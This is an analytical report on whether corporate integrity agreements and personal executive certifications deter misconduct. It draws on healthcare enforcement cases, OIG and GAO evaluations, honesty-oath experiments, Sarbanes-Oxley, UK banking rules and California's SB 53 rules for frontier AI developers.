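The settlement became public in May 2026. Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the company, the three facilities and the three executives must together pay $32 million plus interest, of which $10,224,875 is restitution. The total is slightly more than three times the restitution, close to the triple damages the False Claims Act allows after a trial. The defendants admitted no liability, and the settlement does not release them from criminal liability.

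The company and the executives had already agreed, on 31 July 2025, to a ten-year exclusion from all federal health programmes. The exclusion began in July 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M to Resolve*. Ten years is twice the maximum that the 2026 template allows for a single breach, but the parties negotiated this term instead of waiting for a judge to impose one.

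Both documents attribute the exclusion to CIA violations, but neither identifies which duties Oglethorpe broke. Barnes & Thornburg describes the breach as the failure to return the overpayments that the consultants found. That is plausible because the reviews took place during the CIA's term, but it is the law firm's reading, not a published OIG finding. Neither document alleges that anyone signed a false certification or discloses what the chief executive and the Compliance Officer told OIG in the annual reports.

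Oglethorpe, Inc. was the only party to the CIA on the company's side, so the three executives could not have owed stipulated penalties under it. They still received the same ten-year exclusion as the company and became liable with it for $32 million, which is 640 times the template's maximum penalty for one false certification.

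## Whether integrity agreements have changed conduct in health care

Oglethorpe and Church Street both broke their agreements and lost federal payment, but two failures cannot show how most companies behave under a CIA. OIG and congressional auditors have gathered broader evidence since 2001, mostly companies' opinions and counts of paperwork. Academic studies of billing, quality or repeat offences after a CIA are scarce.

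### What companies told OIG

In 2001 the OIG lawyers who negotiate CIAs requested a survey of the healthcare providers that had signed them. According to HHS OIG's *Results of the Corporate Integrity Agreement Survey* (2001), the providers generally said they would keep their compliance plans and compliance officers after the agreements expired. They were predicting their own behaviour to the agency that supervised them. The survey was also done five years before the Tenet agreement introduced the board resolution in its present form.

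The best evidence on the signatures comes from a one-day meeting that OIG held with drug makers in February 2012. According to HHS OIG's *Report From February 23, 2012, Pharmaceutical Compliance Roundtable* (2012), 42 compliance officers and other compliance professionals attended from 23 manufacturers, all under CIAs. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2012) reports that participants said the yearly resolution led directors to understand compliance better and ask more questions about it, including about their own potential liability. Participants widely agreed that management certifications were valuable and that companies would probably continue them after their CIAs ended.

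These people saw the effects firsthand, but they were an unusual group. The directors and department heads who sign the resolutions and certifications were not invited. A compliance officer has reason to like a rule that makes directors and managers pay attention to compliance. More than 15 OIG staff joined the small-group discussions, including some who monitored the companies represented there. The account also doesn't give any figures on misconduct or on how many participants held each view.

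Participants criticised other parts of their CIAs, which lends some weight to their praise of the certifications. They said tight deadlines could lead companies to adopt generic policies. They thought small-group training worked better than computer courses, but companies chose the courses because completion was easier to track. They also said accompanying sales representatives on visits rarely uncovered specific violations, although it built useful relationships.

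According to HHS OIG's *Focus on Compliance*, OIG held a second meeting in August 2012 with 32 companies, including hospitals, laboratories and ambulance firms, to collect feedback for future agreements. *Board Oversight is a Key Determinant in Corporate Integrity Agreements* (Kusserow, 2017) reports that Tom Herrmann, a consultant and former OIG executive, called personal certifications a "game changer". The article offers no data to support this and appeared on the website of a firm that sells compliance advice.

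### Fifteen nursing home chains

HHS OIG's *Nursing Home Corporations Under Quality of Care Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2009) examined all 15 nursing home corporations whose agreements began between June 2000 and December 2005 and had run for at least a year. Together they operated 1,104 homes. Under these agreements, each corporation paid an independent quality monitor whom OIG had chosen. OIG read the corporations' policies, training logs and complaint records, interviewed their representatives and the monitors, and collected all 168 of the monitors' reports.

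All 15 corporations had the required policies, codes of conduct and training, and all had created or expanded their compliance programmes. OIG also checked whether they acted on the monitors' advice. The monitors' reports contained 611 recommendations, suggestions or concerns, and OIG could follow up 485 of them. The corporations had acted on 75% of those. Another 18% did not appear in later reports, which the monitors took as a sign that the corporation had dealt with the problem. Monitors had to repeat the remaining 6%. Overall, OIG had positive evidence of action on about 60% of the 611 items.

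The results were weaker inside the homes. Federal rules require each home to have a quality committee that meets every quarter, and OIG requested 18 months of minutes from 407 homes. In the four largest chains, the estimated share of homes with minutes for every quarter was 46%, 60%, 68% and 90%. The share that consistently followed up on their own action plans ranged from 9% to 55%. OIG acknowledged that some homes may have met without keeping minutes. It also had no minutes from before the agreements or from homes outside them, so the figures cannot show whether the CIAs helped. Still, they suggest that a head office can adopt a new system long before its local managers use it. For example, one administrator kept the new procedure manuals in her car because she didn't think anything needed to change.

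OIG also wanted to know whether patients received better care. It had data on falls, weight loss and similar problems, and on failures that state inspectors had found, but it drew no conclusion because the industry had no agreed standard for an acceptable result. That reason is not fully convincing, because OIG's appendix says a home's figures can be compared with its earlier ones or with those of other homes, and neither comparison needs an agreed standard. Four corporations credited their CIAs with better care, but OIG did not test the claim.

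The evaluation is relevant to signatures because OIG's list of typical requirements in these agreements includes neither a board resolution nor management certifications. The corporations built their new systems under pressure from monitors and OIG. Two resisted until OIG used monetary penalties, one by refusing to pay its monitor and the other by delaying its monitoring contract for 10 months.

### What the auditors counted

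The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined OIG's database of agreements in *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018) and found that OIG had entered into 652 between July 2005 and July 2017. GAO described how OIG chose, wrote and policed the agreements, but did not try to measure whether companies behaved better.

GAO also read 32 agreements from 2010 onwards, about a tenth of the total for those years. Of the 23 CIAs among them, 18 gave the board specific duties and 12 required management certifications. None of the nine integrity agreements, the version for small practices, had either. GAO cautioned that the sample was too small to generalise from, but companies in it signed CIAs both with and without these requirements in the same period.

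OIG officials told GAO that in about 2012 or 2013 they raised the penalty for a false certification from $5,000 to $50,000 to signal how serious the violation was. Across all 652 agreements, OIG sent only five letters citing a false certification. It had few chances to check statements in person, because it made site visits under only 155 agreements (24%), and a typical visit lasted a day or a day and a half.

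OIG once offered companies with a sound compliance programme a lighter contract, the Certification of Compliance Agreement, which relied more heavily on signatures. For three years, these companies certified annually that they were maintaining their programmes. They still had to report overpayments and certain other events, according to HHS OIG's website, but they did not have to submit the detailed annual reports that a CIA requires. OIG dropped the contract by 2010, and its officials told GAO that the certifications were hard to verify without detailed reports. OIG evidently did not think a signature with little evidence behind it was worth the effort of supervising, though this does not show that the signers lied or that signing had no effect on them.

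### Companies that came back

Critics point to companies that settle, sign a CIA and later settle again. Around the time of the 2012 meeting, Policy & Medicine quoted Gregory Demske, a senior OIG lawyer, as saying that OIG was seeing some big companies "a second and third time" and that a CIA "is not sufficient to deter further misconduct". In the same account, government investigators complained that excluding a drug maker would leave Medicare and Medicaid patients without its patented medicines.

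In a supplement to its report, GAO (2018) named the entities that had signed more than one agreement and those whose agreements OIG had extended.

| Entity | New agreements, July 2005 to July 2017 | Years added to an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CVS Caremark | 4 | 1 |
| Life Care Centers of America | 3 | None |
| Rural/Metro | 3 | None |
| American Medical Response, Calloway Laboratories, CareAll, Inova, Medtronic, Memorial Health, Merck, Odyssey HealthCare, Pfizer, Sanofi-Aventis, Select Medical, University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey | 2 each | None |
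| Novartis Pharmaceuticals | Not among the repeat signers | 5 |
| Serono | Not among the repeat signers | 3 |
| Bayer | Not among the repeat signers | 1 |
| Straub Hospital | Not among the repeat signers | 1 |

The 652 agreements in the database cover about 633 entities. Fifteen of those entities (2.4%) signed more than once, accounting for 34 agreements. The share is 3% including the four others whose agreements OIG extended.

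This is probably an underestimate. The database starts in 2005, so it does not count Tenet, which signed its first agreement in 1994, as a repeat signer. Companies that signed in 2016 had little time to sign again before the count ended. In 2014 OIG also raised the amount of damage to federal programmes at which it would normally seek an agreement. The threshold went from $100,000 to $1 million for larger companies and $500,000 for small ones. A larger company that had signed a CIA and later overcharged Medicare by $900,000 might therefore settle the second case without signing another.

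But a second agreement does not prove that the first one failed. The supplement gives no dates for the agreements, so it does not show whether Pfizer's later misconduct, for example, took place while its earlier agreement was in force. Settlements often cover conduct from years earlier. OIG told GAO that the repeat signers were generally large corporations whose agreements covered different parts of the business. Large companies also have more employees who might break the rules and more who might report it.

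The extensions are more informative, because OIG granted them in response to new allegations that arose while an agreement was in force. Novartis's 2010 agreement already required a board resolution, management certifications and an outside expert's review, according to Xconomy's *Corporate Compliance Programs*. OIG later added five years to it, and the company signed another CIA in 2020. The resolutions and certifications did not keep Novartis out of trouble with the government, though they may have reduced the trouble or brought it to light sooner.

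### Cost and paperwork

Companies and critics agree that CIAs are expensive, but they draw different conclusions. Hospitals complained about the cost as early as 2001, according to Relias Media's *OIG signals increased flexibility on integrity agreements*, and the American Hospital Association opposed the spread of CIAs. Some nursing home corporations told OIG that the money they paid monitors could have gone to staff or buildings, and that compliance work took employees away from residents. None of these accounts gives a total cost to compare with the fraud a CIA might prevent.

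Critics say large companies can afford CIAs. Arnold & Porter's *A Wakeup Call for Cos* (2014) reported the charge that CIAs, like fines, were just the "cost of doing business", along with OIG's reply that billion-dollar settlements alone do not change a company's culture. Both claims are plausible, but neither side offered a measurement. The critics can at least name companies that have signed more than one CIA. OIG's best evidence for a change of culture is the 2009 evaluation, which documents new systems but not a reduction in fraud.

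### Why the effect of signing is hard to isolate

Even if fraud clearly fell after companies signed CIAs, that would not show that the certifications caused the drop. A company under a CIA usually gets an outside reviewer, a more independent Compliance Officer and the threat of exclusion at the same time as the certifications. It may also get new leaders, as when two of the 15 nursing home corporations replaced all their corporate officers during their agreements.

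OIG also does not choose companies at random. A company signs a CIA after the government has caught it, often when its conduct was at its worst, so that conduct might well have improved without the agreement. Kusserow reports that OIG imposes duties on boards when it finds during negotiations that their oversight was inadequate. A simple comparison of companies with and without board resolutions could then make the resolutions look harmful, because the boards that had to sign them were worse to begin with.

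The record also includes only the fraud that someone detects, and a CIA makes detection more likely. Suppose a company sends Medicare 100 false claims a year and the government catches 20 of them. Under a CIA, the number of false claims falls to 50, but the IRO and the staff hotline help the government catch 40% of them instead of 20%. The government still catches 20, even though the company has cut its fraud in half.

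Outside health care, experiments on signing avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning who signs. OIG has published no such trial with CIAs.

### A comparison that would help

The next best evidence would come from the period when some CIAs required management certifications and others did not. If GAO's sample is roughly right, OIG entered into about 240 CIAs between 2010 and July 2017, and about half required the certifications. Researchers could match companies of similar size and type from the two groups and compare how their billing changed.

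Researchers would need a measure that did not depend on anyone suspecting fraud. The IRO's yearly claims review would work because it tests a sample of claims whether or not anyone has complained. But it only starts after the CIA is signed, so researchers would also need Medicare billing data from earlier years, such as how often a hospital used its most expensive codes compared with similar hospitals. If billing improved more at companies with certifications than at those without them, the signatures would be a plausible cause, since both groups had an IRO and faced exclusion.

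The study would probably be too small to find a modest effect. In GAO's sample, 19 of the 32 agreements required a claims review, which suggests about 140 suitable CIAs, or 70 in each group. If the change in companies' error rates has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points between the groups. It would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a two-point cut in the error rate from certifications, though a cut of that size could be worth millions of dollars a year at a large hospital company.

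Drug makers would be harder to study. GAO counted only 37 agreements with them in 12 years, and many concerned marketing, where there is no yearly sample of claims to compare. These limits would weaken a comparison of conduct before and after OIG added board resolutions to drug makers' agreements, around 2008 and 2009.

Researchers could also use the $1 million threshold to test whether CIAs work as a whole. From 2014, a large company that had cost federal programmes $1.1 million was more likely to have to sign a CIA than one that had cost them $900,000, though the two may have been much alike. Researchers could follow both through Medicare's billing data. The threshold is not strict, because OIG also considers harm to patients and a company may bargain over the amount. The comparison also would not separate the effect of the board resolutions and management certifications from that of the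 rest of the agreement.

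## What research on signing and on other certification rules shows

Nobody has isolated the effect of the signatures in CIAs. But researchers have tested honesty statements in experiments, and legislators and regulators in other fields have made executives certify their companies' conduct or answer for it personally. That evidence concerns several ways a certification might change what people do.

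### Four ways a certification could work

A certification could make the signer fear punishment. It could lead the signer to find out what is happening by asking questions that he or she would otherwise not ask. It could remind the signer to be honest when reporting. Or it could give compliance staff more influence, because an executive who needs their assurance before signing has a reason to fix the problems they raise.

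Fear of punishment is the easiest to put into numbers. In the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, a person compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by its likelihood. For someone who signs a false certification, the likelihood has two parts:

Expected cost = chance of detection × chance of proving knowledge × sanction

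The chance of detection is the chance that someone discovers the statement was false. The chance of proving knowledge is the chance that the government can then show the signer knew it was false. The sanction is everything the signer would lose, expressed in money.

Suppose a billing head knows that her department has kept money it owes to Medicare, and she will receive an $18,000 bonus if the department appears compliant for the year. All the figures in the table are invented.

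| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of proving knowledge | Sanction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She signs nothing | 10% | 20% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| She signs without a knowledge qualifier | 10% | 40% | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| She signs "to the best of my knowledge" | 10% | 30% | $500,000 | $15,000 |
| She signs with the qualifier, and an outside reviewer tests her claims | 20% | 30% | $500,000 | $30,000 |

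If she cares only about money, she keeps quiet when she has nothing to sign, because $18,000 is more than $10,000. Of the two certifications, only the unqualified one deters her.

The manager's signature does little to change the chance of detection, because it does not lead anyone to review the claims. It can increase the sanction, because a false statement to the government is itself an offence. Its main effect is on proof, because it gives the government a dated document in which the manager accepted responsibility for the department and stated that it complied. The knowledge qualifier reduces this advantage. If she certifies compliance without the qualifier, the government can argue that she was at least reckless in vouching for something she had not checked, but if she certifies only to the best of her knowledge, the government has to show what she knew.

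Because the three terms multiply, a low value for any one of them keeps the expected cost low. With a 1% chance of detection, even the unqualified certification has an expected cost to her of only $2,000. The outside reviewer in the last row adds more than the signature does. The effect on her also depends on what she believes the figures are, and a manager who has never heard of OIG penalising a false certification may think the chance of a penalty is near zero.

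The formula also shows why punishment alone can make signers less inclined to look for problems. By never opening the audit email, the billing head might lower the chance of proving that he knew to 5%, and his expected cost to $2,500. Directors and chief executives gain less from not knowing, because they also state that they made a reasonable inquiry.

### Signing at the top of the form

For some years the best-known evidence on signatures was a 2012 paper reporting that people cheated less when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. The idea was that signing first would make people think about ethics before they had a chance to lie.

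The paper contained two laboratory experiments and one field experiment. In the laboratory, students solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. They did not know that the researchers could check their scores. Among the 101 students in the first experiment, those who signed at the top overclaimed less, by about one standard deviation, which is very large for so small a change to a form. The second experiment, with 60 students, found a gap about half that size. In the field experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings, and those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 more miles. That looked like greater honesty, because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage to an insurer.

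Governments adopted the idea of signing at the beginning, and one local authority spent six months and $15,000 of staff time moving a signature box. But Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five original researchers, could not reproduce the result in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran six studies with 5,794 people, who rolled dice, unscrambled words or solved the original puzzles for pay. The last study repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people and found practically no effect, though it could have detected one a tenth as large as first reported.

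Kristal and colleagues also published the 2012 field data, in which the two groups of drivers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. Anonymous researchers then examined the file and reported the results with Data Colada, a blog that checks published behavioural research. As many drivers had supposedly covered 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had covered more than 50,000. Round numbers were no more common than others, although thousands of people had supposedly written down their mileage by hand. Half the rows also appeared to be slightly altered copies of the other half, in a different font. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file alone who had done it. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021).

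The finding that failed to replicate was about where people sign, not whether they sign. Kristal and colleagues said they had too little evidence to judge the effect of signing compared with not signing at all. For CIAs, the result removes the case for one easy change, moving the declaration to the start of each certification to get more honest answers.

### Twenty-one ways to promise honesty

A much larger experiment did compare people who made a promise with people who made none. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 honesty oaths against no oath. The research team proposed oaths, chose 20 by vote and added a plain one. The 21,506 participants, in the United Kingdom and the United States, sorted numbers for pay, reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on what they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross. They could under-report without being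 punished.

On average, participants reported 82.3% of their real earnings without an oath and 86.2% with one. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, which is small. An earlier analysis that pooled 124 results estimated the effect of oaths and pledges at 0.27, or as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

Ten of the 21 oaths did better than no oath by a statistically significant margin. The table shows some of the best and worst.

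| What the participant declared | Average share of earnings reported | Participants who under-reported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| That he or she would give honest information in the study (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| The same, but specifically when reporting final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| That misreporting was forbidden, then the plain oath | 89.4% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
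| That dishonest reporting was a fraudulent way of getting money, then the plain oath | 88.2% | 22.2% | 13.7% |
| That he or she was an honest person, then the plain oath | 84.7% | 27.8% | 17.9% |
| The plain oath, sworn upon his or her honour | 84.5% | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| The plain oath, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% | 21.2% |

The wordings that worked best named the act or stated the rule, while appeals to character, honour and trust did little. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that a precise oath leaves people less room to excuse themselves. In their statistical model, the gain from the best wording is 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 after a correction for the fact that the top result among many is usually partly luck.

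However, the table makes the case for careful wording look stronger than it is. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that none of the 20 elaborate oaths was reliably better than the plain one. Forecasts by the project's own experts also had almost no correlation with the actual ranking, so an agency that drafts a certification by intuition has little reason to trust its choice.

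People who took the oath just before reporting declared slightly more of their earnings (87.4%) than those who took it before the task (85.0%). Retyping the oath was on average no better than ticking a box, but it helped with the most precise wording, where people who retyped it declared 92.4% and people who ticked the box declared 86.9%.

The experiment tested the reminder almost on its own, which limits its use. The average participant earned 49 pence and could gain about 17 pence by lying, and nobody's job depended on the answer. Some of the researchers proposed adding features such as a threat of punishment. Two such proposals reached the final list, but the group voted to drop them because testing them properly would have required extra comparison groups. The study therefore cannot show whether an oath and a sanction together do more than either alone. It also did not compare the oaths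 with the same words shown as a simple notice, so the effect may not have come from the promise itself.

The peer-reviewed version, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025), reports the same main results. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*) that researchers still had to find out how well the effects held up in other settings before anyone changed tax forms.

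Managers under a CIA sign something closer to the plain oath. Their certification makes the broad statement that a department complies with federal programme requirements. A sentence such as "my department has repaid every overpayment that internal audit found this year" would resemble the wordings that did best. It might also work because nobody can sign it comfortably without looking up the answer. But the oaths were promises about a report that people were about to make on their own earnings, while a manager vouches for a year of other people's work. A reminder to be honest doesn't help a manager who doesn't know whether the statement is true.

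### Executives who certify the accounts

The largest real-world test began in 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to certify those reports personally.

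Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires officers to state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They must also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness and any fraud involving management. The knowledge qualifier applies to the report's accuracy and does not excuse an officer who never evaluated the controls. Section 906 adds a shorter certification backed by criminal law. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so willfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million.

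On 27 June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. If investors had learned anything new from the signatures, shares of companies that signed should have risen and shares of companies that missed the deadline should have fallen. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found neither effect. Haslem, who taught finance at Florida State University, said the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Florida State University, 2007).

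*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about the same order. It found that shares in companies whose officers certified rose, on average, by more than general market movements would explain. Two careful studies of one event can disagree when the effect is small. Neither study measures conduct, since share prices reflect what investors learn from a signature and are little evidence of whether signing made the officer behave better.

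Managers can make a year's profit look better in two ways. They can adjust accruals, which are the estimates in the accounts, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. Or they can change the business itself by cutting research or putting off maintenance, which researchers call real earnings management. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, estimated both for 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. Manipulation of accruals rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002 and then fell significantly, while real earnings management fell before the Act and rose after it. Companies that had narrowly reached an earnings target showed the same pattern.

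Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers switched to a method that costs shareholders more but is harder to detect. An auditor can challenge an estimate of bad debts but has little basis for objecting to a smaller advertising budget. In an earlier survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of managers said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

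If that is right, the certification moved misconduct into areas that the certified statement did not cover. A chief executive who cancels a research project to reach a target can truthfully certify the accounts, because they correctly record the lower spending. Similarly, a department head under a CIA can truthfully certify compliance with programme rules while pressing doctors to order as many scans as the rules permit.

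Later work has made the finding less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, reran the analysis with different samples and definitions and extended it beyond 2005. Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended partly on research design choices, and the tendency to replace one method with the other was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disputes the switch, finding that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the new rules and that accrual manipulation later returned to its old level, while real earnings management stayed lower.

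None of these studies isolates the effect of the signature. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, strengthened audit committees and required companies to assess their internal controls every year. Accrual manipulation had been unusually high in 2000 and 2001, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The closest thing to evidence on certification itself is a 2006 study by Lobo and Zhou, cited by Cohen and colleagues, which found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously after the certification rule took effect.

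### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification provisions. HealthSouth, a rehabilitation company that signed a CIA in 2005, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy had known of the fraud. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had committed it and hidden it from him. On 28 June 2005 a federal jury in Alabama acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

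Investigators had already uncovered the fraud, and Scrushy faced a long sentence if convicted, but the case failed because prosecutors did not prove that he knew about it. His signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, which was no longer in dispute. To find that he knew they were false, the jury had to believe witnesses who had admitted their own crimes and hoped for lighter sentences. In 2009, in a civil suit that shareholders had brought on HealthSouth's behalf, an Alabama judge applied a lower standard of proof and ordered Scrushy to pay the company almost $2.9 billion.

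Scrushy's acquittal shows why a certification helps prosecutors most when it comes with a record of what the signer saw. If Scrushy had signed after reading written reports from each finance chief, the jury could have read those reports too. Sub-certifications can create that kind of record. One acquittal does not show that certifications are worthless to prosecutors, and juries have convicted other executives of accounting fraud when the documentary evidence was stronger.

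Section 304 of the Act avoids the problem of proving knowledge. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must return bonuses and profits on company shares from the 12 months after the faulty report. In 2016 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the SEC can recover this money even if the officer had no part in the misconduct. The chance of proving knowledge therefore drops out of the deterrence formula, but an innocent officer can lose a year's bonus.

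### British bankers and their named responsibilities

The United Kingdom faced the same problem of proof but chose a different remedy. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in March 2016, covering banks first, insurers from 2018 and most other financial firms from 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and markets, enforces it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

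Despite its name, the regime does not ask executives to certify every year that their firm obeys the law. It has three parts:

- The regulators must approve senior managers before they start, and each has a written statement of the areas for which he or she is responsible.
- The firm itself certifies, at least once a year, that staff in other positions where they could do significant harm are fit and proper to do their jobs.
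- Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity, apply to almost everyone else.

Under the regime, if a firm breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager's statement covers, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator does not have to show that the manager knew of the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulators before the regime began.

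This British rule places the duty on managers personally, and they gain nothing by staying ignorant, because failing to ask can itself be the offence. The 2026 CIA template also requires department heads to monitor their departments, but the company is responsible for any breach.

In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, as the healthcare companies were when OIG surveyed them in 2001, and the PRA had no comparable group of banks outside the regime. The finding is better evidence that firms took the regime seriously than that misconduct fell.

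Few senior managers have been fined. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. The next published fine on a senior manager came in April 2023, seven years after the regime began. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 after finding that he had not obtained enough assurance that a supplier was ready to run the bank's new computer system. When TSB moved its customers to that system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. The former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was fined in 2024.

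Abarca's case is the most useful comparison for a CIA because nobody accused him of lying. The PRA only had to show what he was responsible for, what a competent person in his job would have checked, and what he actually checked.

Staley's second case did concern a statement to a regulator. The FCA found that he had recklessly approved a letter in which Barclays misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles in finance and set the fine at about £1.1 million. Because the letter was about his own life, he could hardly claim not to have known the facts. Executives who certify the work of thousands of employees can make that claim more plausibly, and the reasonable-steps duty is meant to remove that excuse.

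There may be few fines because managers have behaved better, or because investigations are slow and hard to win. Under the deterrence formula, making fault easier to prove achieves little if managers think regulators will rarely pursue them. But the regime also works before any breach. A bank has to decide in writing who is responsible for what, and a manager who inherits an area has a personal reason to ask about its problems.

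In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes intended to halve the regime's overall burden. It would take firms' yearly certification of staff out of legislation, so that the regulators could replace it with something lighter, and reduce the number of senior roles that need approval in advance. The FCA and PRA consulted at the same time on smaller changes, including more time to fill a role after an unexpected departure. The proposals kept senior managers' personal responsibility and made the larger cuts to routine paperwork. That is a reasonable judgement about which part matters, although neither the Treasury nor the regulators had measured the effects of the two parts separately.

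### Facebook's chief executive and the Justice Department's compliance officers

Two American examples come closer to the CIA model. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a 20-year order to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had broken an earlier privacy order. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that Facebook complies with the privacy programme the order requires, and every year that it complies with the whole order. The FTC warned that individuals who certify falsely could face civil and criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it did too little to hold Zuckerberg himself accountable.

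In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with the order and proposed tighter restrictions, relying partly on an independent assessor's findings of gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC accused only the company and did not allege that Zuckerberg had certified falsely. The assessor's role resembles that of the IRO in a CIA, and these events suggest that outside inspection did more than the quarterly signatures to reveal the problems. However, Facebook disputed the allegations, and the signatures may have led to repairs that outsiders never saw.

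The Justice Department has used certifications mainly to strengthen the position of compliance staff. In March 2022 Kenneth Polite, then head of its Criminal Division, announced that prosecutors would consider adding a certification requirement when companies settle criminal cases. At the end of the settlement's term, the chief executive and chief compliance officer would both certify that the company's compliance programme was reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations and was working effectively. The commodities company Glencore accepted the requirement in its May 2022 plea agreement over foreign bribery.

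Polite presented the requirement as a way to ensure that compliance officers got the information they needed and could raise concerns before the company declared itself reformed. Because the chief executive needs the officer's signature, the officer can refuse to sign until the company pays for a missing control. Compliance officers replied that they would carry personal risk for decisions others had made, which might discourage good people from taking the job. Both effects are plausible, and the Justice Department has not published evidence on either. The department's certification comes once, near the end of a term that often lasts about three years, so an officer has the most leverage in the final months. Under a CIA, the Compliance Officer can withhold a signature every year.

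## What AI executives and directors must sign now, and what has been proposed

No AI law in force in late 2026 appears to require executives to personally certify their company's conduct each year, as CIAs require of healthcare executives. The laws written for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, instead require the company to publish documents and penalise it if they are false. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but the bill did not become law.

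### What a company must state in California

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, carry it out and comply with it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

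These developers also publish a report with each new model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the report must cover the risk of catastrophe, the results of the company's assessments, and how much outside evaluators were involved. For models they use internally, developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. Those summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

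No officer has to sign any of these documents. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides who approves what. Directors receive quarterly reports of staff concerns, much as a board under a CIA hears from the Compliance Officer, but they do not have to state any conclusion about them.

The company may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with its framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere statement that nobody had checked might not qualify. This exception gives the company a reason to make the kind of reasonable inquiry that directors under a CIA say they have made.

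Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. *AI at the Frontier* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) lists false statements about risk and breaches of the company's own framework among the grounds. The maximum is 20 times what a company owes for a false certification under a CIA, but at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers subject to it. SB 53 has no sanction comparable to exclusion.

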